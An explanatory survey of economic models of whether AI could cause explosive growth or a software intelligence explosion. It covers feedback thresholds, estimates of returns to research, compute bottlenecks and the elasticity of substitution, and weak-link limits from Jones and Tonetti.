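Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth in the model's default run passes 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth reaches 30% a year when AI can do 50–70% of tasks. These results already include some bottlenecks, because the elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6. Potlogea and Ho had expected explosive growth to require much more automation.

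One version of the model includes assumptions meant to slow growth. AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors think there is an even chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks, and workers whose jobs disappear never find others. In this version, growth is 12% a year when 40% of tasks are automated, and it still becomes explosive around full automation.

The default run has two results that are hard to believe. It puts world growth at 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. It also puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, roughly a quarter of world output and fifty times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate project. The investment figure is so high because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, which makes automating their jobs a little sooner worth a great deal. Potlogea and Ho are unsure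 whether investors are missing an enormous opportunity or can see obstacles that the model leaves out.

The model conservatively holds general TFP constant, so AI adds labour but does not lead to better drugs or cheaper batteries. Including such progress would often have made growth hyperbolic and future consumption infinite, which is a problem for a model in which a planner maximises consumption.

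### Three research sectors and two loops

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treated AI as the latest stage of two centuries of automation and asked when it could lead to a singularity. In *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, Jones (2026) replaced a flawed proof from that paper with a more elegant one found by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. The original paper modeled a single kind of research. Davidson and colleagues model three kinds, on software, hardware and everything else. The distinction matters because the returns to research differ so much between them.

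In the model, the amount of AI labour depends on the number and quality of chips and on how efficiently software uses them. More AI labour leads to still more through two feedback loops. In the technological loop, AI researchers improve software and chips, so the same money runs more AI researchers. In the economic loop, AI raises output, and people spend part of the extra output on chips and research.

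Growth leads to a singularity when the two loops together are strong enough:

fS + 5fH + 0.53fA + fY > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI has automated: fS in software research, fH in hardware research, fA in all other research, and fY in the production of goods and services. An intuitive way to read the formula is to add 1% to the stock of AI labour and see how much more AI labour that leads to.

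- **Software research.** If AI does half the tasks, 1% more AI labour means about 0.5% more research effort. The returns to software research are about 1, so software becomes 0.5% more efficient and the same chips do 0.5% more work.
- **Hardware research.** The returns here are about 5. Chip efficiency has grown about five times as fast as the research workforce behind it, so the same half of the tasks would yield 2.5%.
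- **Other research.** The returns are about 0.32, the estimate by Bloom and colleagues. Better technology also leads to more investment in ordinary capital, which raises output further. Dividing 0.32 by labour's share of income, about 0.6, gives 0.53.
- **Production.** AI labour raises output directly, and the extra output buys more chips.

If these contributions add up to more than 1%, each round of growth is larger than the one before. If they add up to less, the rounds shrink and growth settles at a steady rate.

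| Tasks that AI has automated | Total | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in every sector | 0.75 | No singularity |
| 13% in every sector | 1.0 | Threshold |
| All software research, nothing else | 1.0 | Threshold |
| 20% of hardware research, nothing else | 1.0 | Threshold |
| All other research, nothing else | 0.53 | No singularity |
| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | Singularity in about 16 years |
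| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | Singularity in about 9 years |
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | Singularity in about 6 years |

The times for 15% and 20% come from a figure in the paper. The text swaps them, which must be a mistake, since more automation should bring the singularity closer.

Hardware research accounts for about two-thirds of the total when AI automates every sector equally. Automating a task in hardware research counts five times as much as automating one in production. (*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, puts this at about ten times, which is closer to the ratio between hardware and other research.) Before the paper appeared, Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* had also rated hardware above software. It gave software a roughly 50% chance of sustaining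 an acceleration by itself, better chip technology 65%, and the production of more chips 80%.

Software alone barely reaches the threshold for explosive growth, and only when AI does essentially all the research. Automating just 5% of tasks in the other three sectors then adds a substantial 0.33, mostly from hardware.

The total indicates whether growth becomes explosive, but doesn't reliably indicate when. Automating all of software and 5% of everything else gives a lower total than automating 20% of everything, yet it leads to the singularity three years earlier, presumably because software already improves much faster than the rest of the economy. If the total is just above the threshold, the singularity may be many decades away.

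### Testing the six-year figure

The estimate of returns to software research comes from chess engines, and returns could be quite different for software that trains and runs general AI models. If the true figure were 0.5 instead of 1, full software automation with 5% automation elsewhere would total 0.83, too low for a singularity. In that scenario, a singularity would require a figure above about 0.67. The threshold for automation in every sector would rise only from 13% to about 14% if the figure were 0.5.

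That threshold depends more on the returns to semiconductor research. The estimate of 5 assumes that this research received no help from advances in other industries. Trammell and Korinek note that this may not be true. If half of the improvement came from elsewhere, the returns would be 2.5, and AI would have to automate about 20% of tasks in every sector to reach the threshold.

The speed of the simulation is harder to defend than the threshold. With 10% of tasks automated in every sector, the model never reaches a singularity, but its output still doubles every year. According to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, automating 8% of tasks is enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate. Going from 8% to 10% automation shouldn't raise growth from perhaps twice today's rate to 100% a year, so the simulation probably gets much of its speed from the recent AI trends it starts from.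 Davidson and colleagues themselves call the investment rates it implies unrealistic, and their appendix contains a slower version. The six-year figure is best read as an illustration of how quickly the loops could work if money were no obstacle.

Other models produce much slower growth at much higher levels of automation. In the extreme scenario of *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and growth reaches 15% a year. Korinek also co-wrote the paper with the faster growth, so the gap comes from what each model includes, not from different schools of economics. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider even 10% growth extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years, although they expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing very rapidly.

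The model may understate what AI could do because it treats better software as more AI workers of the same ability. Ord points out that, in models of this kind, AI could also do research to make itself more intelligent, and would presumably choose whichever mix of more workers and more intelligence worked best.

Davidson and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at exactly 1, so a large enough supply of AI labour can always make up for a shortage of human work. Of their assumptions, this is the most likely to make the 13% threshold too low. They acknowledge that it rules out bottlenecks from tasks that only people can do, and that such bottlenecks would weaken the loops as AI labour became more plentiful. In that case, growth could accelerate without limit only if AI kept taking over new tasks fast enough.

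## Could AI software improve itself explosively on a fixed stock of chips?

Better software can speed up AI research without any new factories. A company that wants more or better chips has to wait years for manufacturing and construction, but as GovAI points out, it can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately. A software intelligence explosion would be a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress driven by such improvements, with the number of chips and human researchers held fixed. If it is possible, it is probably the fastest route to AI far more capable than people. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, warn that companies might concentrate on automating their own research, so AI progress could speed up greatly before most of the world knew.

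Software here includes training algorithms, synthetic training data, methods for improving a model after its main training, and better ways to use computing power (compute) when the model runs. GovAI estimates that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could do the work of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands these companies employ now. An explosion depends on whether such a workforce could keep expanding and improving itself faster than new ideas became harder to find.

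### Returns to software research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the basic argument in a 2025 Forethought paper. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if the returns to research, r, are above 1.

Researchers estimate r from the history of a particular kind of software. If its efficiency doubled six times while the cumulative research behind it doubled five times, r was 1.2. The estimates below come from a comparison in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026).

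| Type of software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Ho and Whitfill produced the language-model estimate and the higher vision estimate. The lower vision estimate comes from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). According to Forethought, the evidence from image recognition originally gave about 1.4. Davidson and Houlden raised the figure because better software can do new things as well as do the same things with less compute, and lowered it partly because compute for experiments is limited. Eth and Davidson made similar allowances for compute and settled on a range of 0.5 to 2.

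The estimates are highest for the software most like today's general AI systems, but the ranges overlap so much that this difference could be chance. GovAI calculates that if r were between 1.2 and 1.9 and stayed there, and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing at ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation.

The result also depends on how much AI speeds up research when it first takes over the work, and on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden's model includes both, but its inputs are rough. One reader objected that half the inputs to one estimate were guesses by five laboratory employees.

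### How reliable are the estimates?

Nobody has a good count of the research that went into modern AI. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models uses the number of published papers on language processing. That count leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a technique used in modern language models that came largely from computer vision research.

They also measure research effort using OpenAI's spending on compute and its number of staff. The growth rates are continuous, so 1.1 a year means roughly tripling. Compute grew at 1.3 a year and staff at 0.85. With a weight of two-thirds on compute, research effort grew at about 1.15. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1, so r is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96. Counting research this way therefore moves the estimate for language models from well above the threshold to just below it.

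Neither measure is clearly better. The company figures leave out academic research, which probably grew more slowly than research at AI companies. Including it would lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise the estimate of r. The output data are also weak, because they give only an average rate of software progress, which Ho and Whitfill have to assume was constant.

The model may also fail at the speed of an intelligence explosion. Jones designed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but an explosion could multiply the research workforce many times over in a few years. Taken literally, the model implies that unlimited researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes, when in practice they would have to wait for their experiments to finish. It also treats better AI as more AI workers, but Ho and Whitfill doubt that even infinitely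 many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would have much effect on the world.

### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli's model drops the assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. If they could, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many different tasks, and AI can improve in two ways:

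- **Capability** is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
- **Efficiency** is how much research AI produces per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. Doing a task better also counts as efficiency, because the model treats one excellent piece of work as equivalent to a larger amount of adequate work.

Suppose efficiency improves but capability does not. AI does its own tasks ever more cheaply, while people still have to do the others. With an elasticity of substitution (sigma) of 0.61 between tasks, the value Tadepalli uses, the most that unlimited AI labour could do is multiply research output by:

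(1 / human-only share)^(1 / (1 − σ))

If AI can do half the tasks, this ceiling is about six times what people would produce alone, and if it can do 90% of them, the ceiling is about 370 times. But if capability stops improving, the ceiling stops rising, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

If capability improves but efficiency does not, the chips can supply only a fixed amount of AI labour, perhaps equivalent to 10,000 researchers. Each newly automated task leaves less of that labour for the others, and total research can never exceed what the AIs and the human staff could do together. Since ideas keep getting harder to find, a workforce of fixed size makes slower and slower progress.

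A software intelligence explosion therefore requires the model's measure of returns to be above 1 for each kind of improvement. The lower of the two eventually determines the pace of growth, however high the other is. Eth and Davidson's argument starts from full automation, but in this model people always do some of the tasks, and progress can still accelerate if their share of the tasks shrinks quickly enough.

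### The ratio for efficiency

The returns for efficiency are the growth rate of AI efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. This is the same r as before, applied to the compute a model uses when it runs.

Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth, again as continuous yearly rates:

| Evidence | Growth rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware | 1.17 | 1/2 |
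| Compute needed to train a language model to a fixed standard, 2012–2023 | 0.99 | 1/6 |
| Compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard | 0.92 | 1/6 |
| Improvements in language-model training that work equally well at any scale, 2012–2023 | 0.09 | 1/6 |

The weighted average is 0.92, which means efficiency grows about 2.5 times a year. Research staff at the leading laboratories grew at a rate of 0.86, or about 2.4 times a year. The ratio is 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, so each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. Efficiency has to at least double to sustain the next doubling of research.

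The margin is so small that it depends heavily on the choice of evidence. The price data alone would give a ratio of 1.36. These data are closest to what the model requires, but they cover only a few AI models with downloadable weights, from April 2024 to November 2025.

The 0.09 in the last row would give a ratio of only about 0.1, and it may be especially relevant here. It comes from a study that split a 6,930-fold improvement in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 into a factor of about 2,700 from changes whose benefit depended on the scale of training and a factor of only 2.6 from everything else. During a software intelligence explosion, companies would have no additional chips for larger training runs. If most past improvements paid off only because training runs kept growing, the historical rate of efficiency growth overstates how fast efficiency would grow on a fixed stock of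 chips.

### The ratio for capability

There is no complete list of AI research tasks or record of which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates the change in AI's share from the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives a model tasks and compares its success rate with how long each task takes a skilled person. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person four hours, however long the model itself takes.

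METR's updated set of 228 tasks, released in January 2026, mostly covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Frontier models' time horizons doubled every 196 days on average from 2019 to 2025, and every 131 days from 2023 onwards. Tadepalli uses the faster trend because it covers the period when companies have been applying AI to research.

Converting a time horizon into a share of tasks requires an estimate of how research work is divided between short and long tasks. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, and uses METR's own tasks as a stand-in for research. Tasks longer than four hours make up about 74% of the human hours in the sample, and tasks longer than eight hours make up 37%. The fitted curve implies that each time the horizon doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. If that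 work starts at 40% of the total, it falls to 16% after one doubling and 6.5% after two.

The calculation then has five steps.

1. Doubling every 131 days is a continuous growth rate of 1.93 a year.
2. About 46% of this growth comes from better software. The rest comes from larger training runs, which a fixed stock of chips would rule out. That leaves 0.88.
3. The share of work that only people can do shrinks 1.31 times as fast as the horizon grows, or at a rate of 1.16.
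4. People can concentrate on the remaining tasks, so the ceiling on research rises faster than their share of tasks shrinks. Dividing by 1 − σ, which is 0.39, gives 2.97.
5. Dividing by the 0.86 growth rate of research effort gives 3.45.

Each doubling of cumulative research therefore raises the ceiling about elevenfold, when twofold would be enough.

This ratio is well above 1, but it is based on little data. The fitted curve depends on the 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. GovAI reports that the best AI systems already complete research tasks that take experts hours to days, so the estimate relies on the task lengths with the fewest measurements. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which real research often lacks.

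Fitting the curve to tasks longer than one hour instead of four lowers the ratio to about 1.4, and so does assuming that tasks cannot substitute for one another at all. Neither change alone makes capability the obstacle, but if both are right, the ratio falls to about 0.5 and capability does become the obstacle.

### What the 49% means

To see how these uncertainties combine, Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times, drawing the inputs at random from ranges based on published evidence. In 49% of the draws, both ratios were above 1, producing a software intelligence explosion. Only the capability ratio was above 1 in 37%, only the efficiency ratio in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%.

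The 49% is the share of draws from input ranges that Tadepalli chose, and Tadepalli says it is not the probability that an explosion will happen. The model also leaves out some important things, including the possibility that AI becomes much better than any person at choosing research directions, which the model represents only as greater efficiency.

The finding that efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle is more robust. Efficiency had the lower of the two ratios in 80% of the draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24%. The rest depends on how the inputs combine. An explosion occurred in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

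The model's most serious omission is compute for experiments. In the model, chips only run AI researchers, who need none to test their ideas. When Tadepalli includes experimental compute in past research effort, the growth rate of that effort rises from 0.86 to 1.15, and the efficiency ratio falls from 1.07 to 0.80.

### Would researchers run out of experiments?

AI research is largely experimental. People often cannot tell whether a new training method works until they have trained a model with it, which takes compute. Millions of AI systems working as researchers could choose and design experiments better than today's staff do, but on a fixed stock of chips they would eventually run out of ways to learn more from each experiment. Since ideas get harder to find, each further advance would then take more experiments than the last, and progress would slow.

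How soon this would happen depends on sigma, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, calculates how much faster software could improve if AI researchers were unlimited but compute stayed fixed. He gives the two inputs equal weight today. The table restates his results in terms of sigma.

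| Sigma | Maximum speed of software progress |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | no maximum |

Researchers at Epoch AI pointed to an estimate of about 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, progress could never exceed about six times today's pace, and it would slow from there as ideas became harder to find.

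Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure sigma in AI research itself. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The more a company responds by increasing compute per employee, the easier it must be to substitute one for the other. They estimated sigma at 2.58, which means that labour can readily replace compute.

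They then considered the possibility that research needs experiments close in size to the largest training runs, rather than just compute in general. Those runs have grown enormously, so each such experiment has become more expensive. With this change, the estimate of sigma fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A sigma of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

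The two estimates lead to opposite conclusions about an explosion. In the notation used earlier:

- With sigma above 1, growth is explosive if r is above 1.
- With sigma equal to 1, r has to be higher, because compute stays fixed while labour grows. Ho and Whitfill put compute's weight at about two-thirds, so r would have to exceed 3. None of the central estimates in the earlier table comes close.
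- With sigma below 1, growth is explosive only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could then cause an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data cannot settle which estimate is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assume that it was always a third of what they used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is a particular problem for the estimate near zero, because it implies that the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run never changes, so the data cannot show how much that number matters. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the near-zero estimate could be badly wrong.

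### Can better software make experiments cheaper?

Davidson's main reply is that better software increases the number of experiments as well as the number of researchers. If an algorithm needs half as much compute to train a model of given ability, the same chips can train twice as many such models. Both inputs to research then double, so research effort doubles whatever the value of sigma. The condition for an explosion is again that r exceeds 1.

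AI software could improve itself explosively on a fixed stock of chips only if experiments on models of a fixed ability remain useful. If researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, better software doesn't help, because the best models improve along with the experimental ones. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether researchers can use small experiments to predict what will work at the largest scale.

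History gives some support to Davidson. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so researchers could run fewer near-frontier experiments in total. If such experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. But a leading laboratory that increased its budget quickly enough could have kept running as many large experiments as before, even as the world total fell. GovAI considers the evidence mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, but other results may be a poor guide to the largest models.

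A comment on Davidson's article raises a different difficulty for low values of sigma. Over 13 years, compute for AI experiments grew by a factor of about 100 million, while human research labour grew by a factor of perhaps 1,000 to 10,000. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. If compute and labour were poor substitutes, that share should have shrunk, because companies would by now have far more compute than their staff could use. This counts against a low sigma for raw compute, but it doesn't rule out a shortage of near-frontier experiments, since a company needs ever more compute just to keep running the same number of those.

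Davidson also doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply to AI research. The estimates come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would increase AI labour by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of having workers who are smarter or think faster. In a survey of only eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. That would match the maximum speed-up implied by the manufacturing estimate, without any superhuman AI.

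Davidson concludes that sigma is probably between 0.83 and 1. In that range, a shortage of compute makes little difference until AI labour is about 100,000 times the human contribution, so an explosion could progress far before it stalled. He gives a 10–40% chance that, within a year and without more hardware, better software will achieve the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute. This is lower than Forethought's estimate of roughly 50% for the software loop, partly because Forethought asked only whether progress would accelerate, not how far it would go.

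## Why might slow-improving tasks keep growth modest?

A shortage of compute may hold back AI research, and the wider economy depends on many more things that could run short. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet its owner is far less than 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones uses the term "weak links" for essential tasks like this one that improve slowly and so hold back total output, however fast other tasks improve.

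Economists also call this idea the O-ring theory, after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Kremer, who built the population model described earlier, published the theory in 1993. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) gives the example of a car in which some parts could probably cope with 300 miles an hour, but the other parts limit its top speed.

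### One scarce task

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, express weak links as a formula. If Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task that an economy completes, its total output is:

Y = (Y₁^((σ − 1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ − 1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ − 1))

Sigma (σ) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When it is below 1, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is negative, so a task completed in enormous quantities adds almost nothing to the sum in brackets. Total output therefore cannot exceed the amount of the scarcest task.

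Suppose a law firm has only two tasks, drafting contracts and negotiating them, and sigma is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use. With 100 units of each task, the firm's output is 74. If software doubles the drafting, output rises to 93. Ten times the original drafting would raise output to 99.8, and even an infinite amount would raise it only to 100, 35% more than at the start.

The firm can do better by retraining its drafters as negotiators. If drafters made up half the staff, the firm now completes 200 units of negotiation, and its output rises to 200, or 2.7 times the original level. In a whole economy, the ceiling on output likewise rises 2.7 times each time the share of tasks that need people halves, as long as the displaced workers are equally good at the remaining tasks.

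### What infinite software would be worth

If nobody changes jobs, the gain from making a task infinitely productive depends only on sigma and on the task's current share of GDP, s. Output is multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. In a talk in May 2026, Jones concluded that infinite software would make the country "just 2% richer", assuming an elasticity of substitution (sigma) of 0.5. Jones and Tonetti make the same calculation for cognitive labour, which they take to be half of all labour and therefore about a third of GDP.

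| Sigma | Gain from infinite software | Gain from infinite cognitive labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 240% |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

The software example is a good guide to the value of having more of what software does now, but it leaves out the main reason people expect so much from AI: software could start doing tasks that people do today. The figures for cognitive labour include that possibility, but they assume that office workers who lose their jobs produce nothing afterwards. If those workers all moved into physical jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the gain at a sigma of 0.3 would be about 48% instead of 19%. Spread over 20 years, the 48% gain would add two percentage points a year to growth, roughly doubling the American rate, but only for those 20 years.

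Much therefore depends on sigma, which nobody has measured directly for tasks. Jones and Tonetti instead use estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. These average 0.3 in one review and are 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7 in two recent papers. They should be upper limits for sigma, because firms can also respond to costs by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute than the tasks themselves are. The estimates are well below the value of 1 in the model by Davidson and colleagues, and mostly below the 0.6 in Epoch AI's GATE model.

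Jones and Tonetti also cite the share of American income that goes to computers and other information technology. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. A sigma below 1 predicts a falling share. But if sigma were 0.3 and computers still did only the tasks they did in the 1970s, their share would have shrunk almost to nothing. Presumably it stayed near 3% because computers kept taking over new tasks, so these data are as much evidence of how far automation has spread as of how strongly weak links limit growth.

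### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol described in the 1960s how slow-improving work comes to dominate an economy. Performing a Beethoven string quartet takes as many players and minutes as it did two centuries ago. Factories produce far more per worker than they did then, so they can pay higher wages, and orchestras have to raise pay too or lose their musicians. Concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. If people still want them, a growing share of spending goes to work that hardly improves.

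This lowers the growth rate of the whole economy, which is the average of each industry's growth rate, weighted by spending. If half of all spending at first goes on goods whose productivity rises by 10% a year and half on services that improve by 0.5%, workers can change industries, and sigma is 0.3, then growth starts at about 5% and falls to 2.5% after 20 years and below 1% after 50. By year 50, productivity in the factories is still rising by 10% a year, but the goods have become so cheap that they make up only 4% of spending.

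Aghion and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI in 2017, suggesting that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. In their account, the cost disease helps explain how growth could stay so steady through two centuries of automation. Machines took over more and more tasks, and those tasks became cheap.

### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti try to measure how much of American growth came from automation. Total factor productivity (TFP) in private business rose by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023, and the increase could have come from better machines, people becoming better at their tasks, or other improvements. To separate these sources, Jones and Tonetti need to know how fast machines took over tasks. Automation concentrates people on fewer tasks, which raises output per worker even if nobody becomes better at anything.

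They estimate that machines took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. With sigma at 0.3, concentrating workers on fewer tasks would by itself have raised labour's measured productivity by 1.7/0.7, or 2.4% a year. By their measure, it actually rose 2.3% a year, which leaves −0.1% a year for people's improvement at individual tasks and all other sources combined. Machines must then have caused the growth. Since capital earned only about 35% of income, machines' productivity at the tasks they performed must have risen at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's.

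People have barely improved since 1950 in the official statistics, which already subtract the effect of better education. Jones and Tonetti think that, without a computer, a graduate today would probably not be much better at inverting matrices or writing essays than a graduate in 1950.

The calculation depends on the assumption that the next tasks to be automated use, on average, at least as much labour as the other tasks people still do. Jones and Tonetti base this on Moravec's paradox, roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. Long calculations, for example, took people many hours and were among the first things computers did. If machines had instead taken over tasks that used little labour, automation would explain less of the growth in output per worker, and people's own improvement would explain more.

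No statistical agency records when each task was automated, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research feature to estimate it. Deep Research listed at least 100 essential tasks for each industry, all of which people could in principle do, and estimated how far each was automated in successive decades. By these estimates, on average, about a third of the tasks in private business were automated in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In a draft from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti called this method the "weak link" in their results.

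They then calculate what would have happened if machines had improved as fast as they did, but only at tasks already automated in 1950. TFP growth over the next 73 years would have been at least 87% lower, with productivity rising by about 12% instead of 140%. Even extremely capable machines contribute little if they are confined to a third of the tasks, because those tasks become cheap and the rest limit output. Engineers would probably have worked on different machines if automation could not spread to new tasks, so the calculation is better read as a measure of how much that spread mattered than as a plausible alternative history.

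The 87% is fairly sensitive to sigma. It falls to 57% if sigma is 0.1 and rises to 134% if sigma is 0.5, which means productivity would have declined. The estimates from ChatGPT are a bigger worry. If machines took over tasks at only half the rate it reported, their minimum advantage over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the data no longer support the claim that machines caused nearly all the growth.

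### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti use a model in which output funds research, and research lets machines take over more tasks in production and in research itself. They run it with machines improving at two different speeds.

In one simulation, machines keep improving at the pace they have in American private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate. In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and the model reaches a singularity around 2060.

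Long-run growth depends on whether people must always do some tasks. If machines eventually do every task, both simulations end in a singularity. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In the slower simulation, however, incomes in these two futures are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so GDP statistics would be almost no help in predicting which one was coming.

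These numbers have changed repeatedly. Income in 2060 was 19% above the constant-growth path in the January draft, 13% above it in the March draft, and 15% above it in Jones's slides from May. The slides also show a higher growth rate in the faster simulation, 13% by 2040. Jones and Tonetti released a further version as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper on 23 November 2026.

One of the changes affects whether the model predicts a singularity. As with the feedback exponent, a value above 1 for the model's overall feedback leads to a singularity. If historical trends continue, this value was above 1 in the January draft but 0.95 in March. At 0.95, growth eventually becomes steady at 19% a year, but the economy takes far more than a century to approach that rate. The historical data therefore put the United States almost exactly on the boundary, and a slightly different estimate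 of past automation is enough to move it across. The prediction of slow growth over the next few decades is less sensitive to that estimate, because feedback this close to 1 acts slowly whether it is above or below 1.

Growth could also exceed the faster simulation's rate. That simulation assumes the whole economy automates at the computer industry's past pace, with machines taking over about 4% of the remaining human tasks each year, and AI could automate tasks faster. Jones, who has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026, calls the analysis in his essay speculative and likely to prove wrong in many respects.

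### How fast would machines have to take over?

Weak links hold growth back only while people are still needed for them, so growth can accelerate despite them if, as Davidson and colleagues point out, AI takes over the remaining human tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's formula implies how fast that is. Let x be the yearly rate at which the share of tasks that need people shrinks. Let n be the growth rate of the workforce plus any improvement in people's own productivity. The economy can keep growing at a rate g only if:

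x ≥ (1 − σ) × (g − n)

The human share of tasks has to shrink fast enough to make up for the growth that people cannot supply, and it has to shrink faster when sigma is lower. The table gives the highest growth rate that could last if the workforce neither grew nor improved. Actual growth would also depend on building enough machines.

| Time for the human share of tasks to halve | Maximum growth, sigma 0.3 | Maximum growth, sigma 0.6 |
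|---|---|---|
| 41 years (the historical rate) | 2.4% | 4.3% |
| 20 years | 5% | 9% |
| 10 years | 10% | 19% |
| 4 years | 28% | 54% |
| 2 years | 64% | 138% |

If x is constant, growth can be fast but has a limit. Growth keeps accelerating only if x keeps rising, and a singularity requires the human share to fall to zero by some definite date.

In a 2023 debate with Besiroglu about whether AI could break the historical pattern, Clancy describes an economy in which machines take over 1% of research tasks each year. The people who did those tasks move to the remaining ones, each of which gets 1% more labour. But ideas get harder to find, so each task needs 1% more labour every year. The two effects cancel, and growth stays at 2% a year as long as some tasks are not automated. Clancy thinks the twentieth century looked much like this.

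Besiroglu replies that earlier machines each automated a small piece of production, and that firms had to reorganise around each one. An AI system that can do whatever a person can could take over many tasks at once. It would also need less human engineering, because developers can make AI more capable by using more compute, and the supply of compute grows with investment. Besiroglu expects AI to go from automating 20% of tasks to 90% in no more than a few decades. That would halve the human share three times, from 80% to 10%. If this took 30 years, growth could average about 10% a year with sigma at 0.3, or 19% with sigma at 0.6, which is close to the 20% that the two debaters count as explosive.

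He also argues that weak links might make growth more abrupt. While some tasks still need people, most of the abundant automated work is wasted, like the law firm's infinite supply of contracts. When machines take over the last of those tasks, all that unused capacity becomes valuable at once. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, too, the singularity arrives only after the last weak links are gone. A long period of modest growth would then be poor evidence that growth would stay modest.

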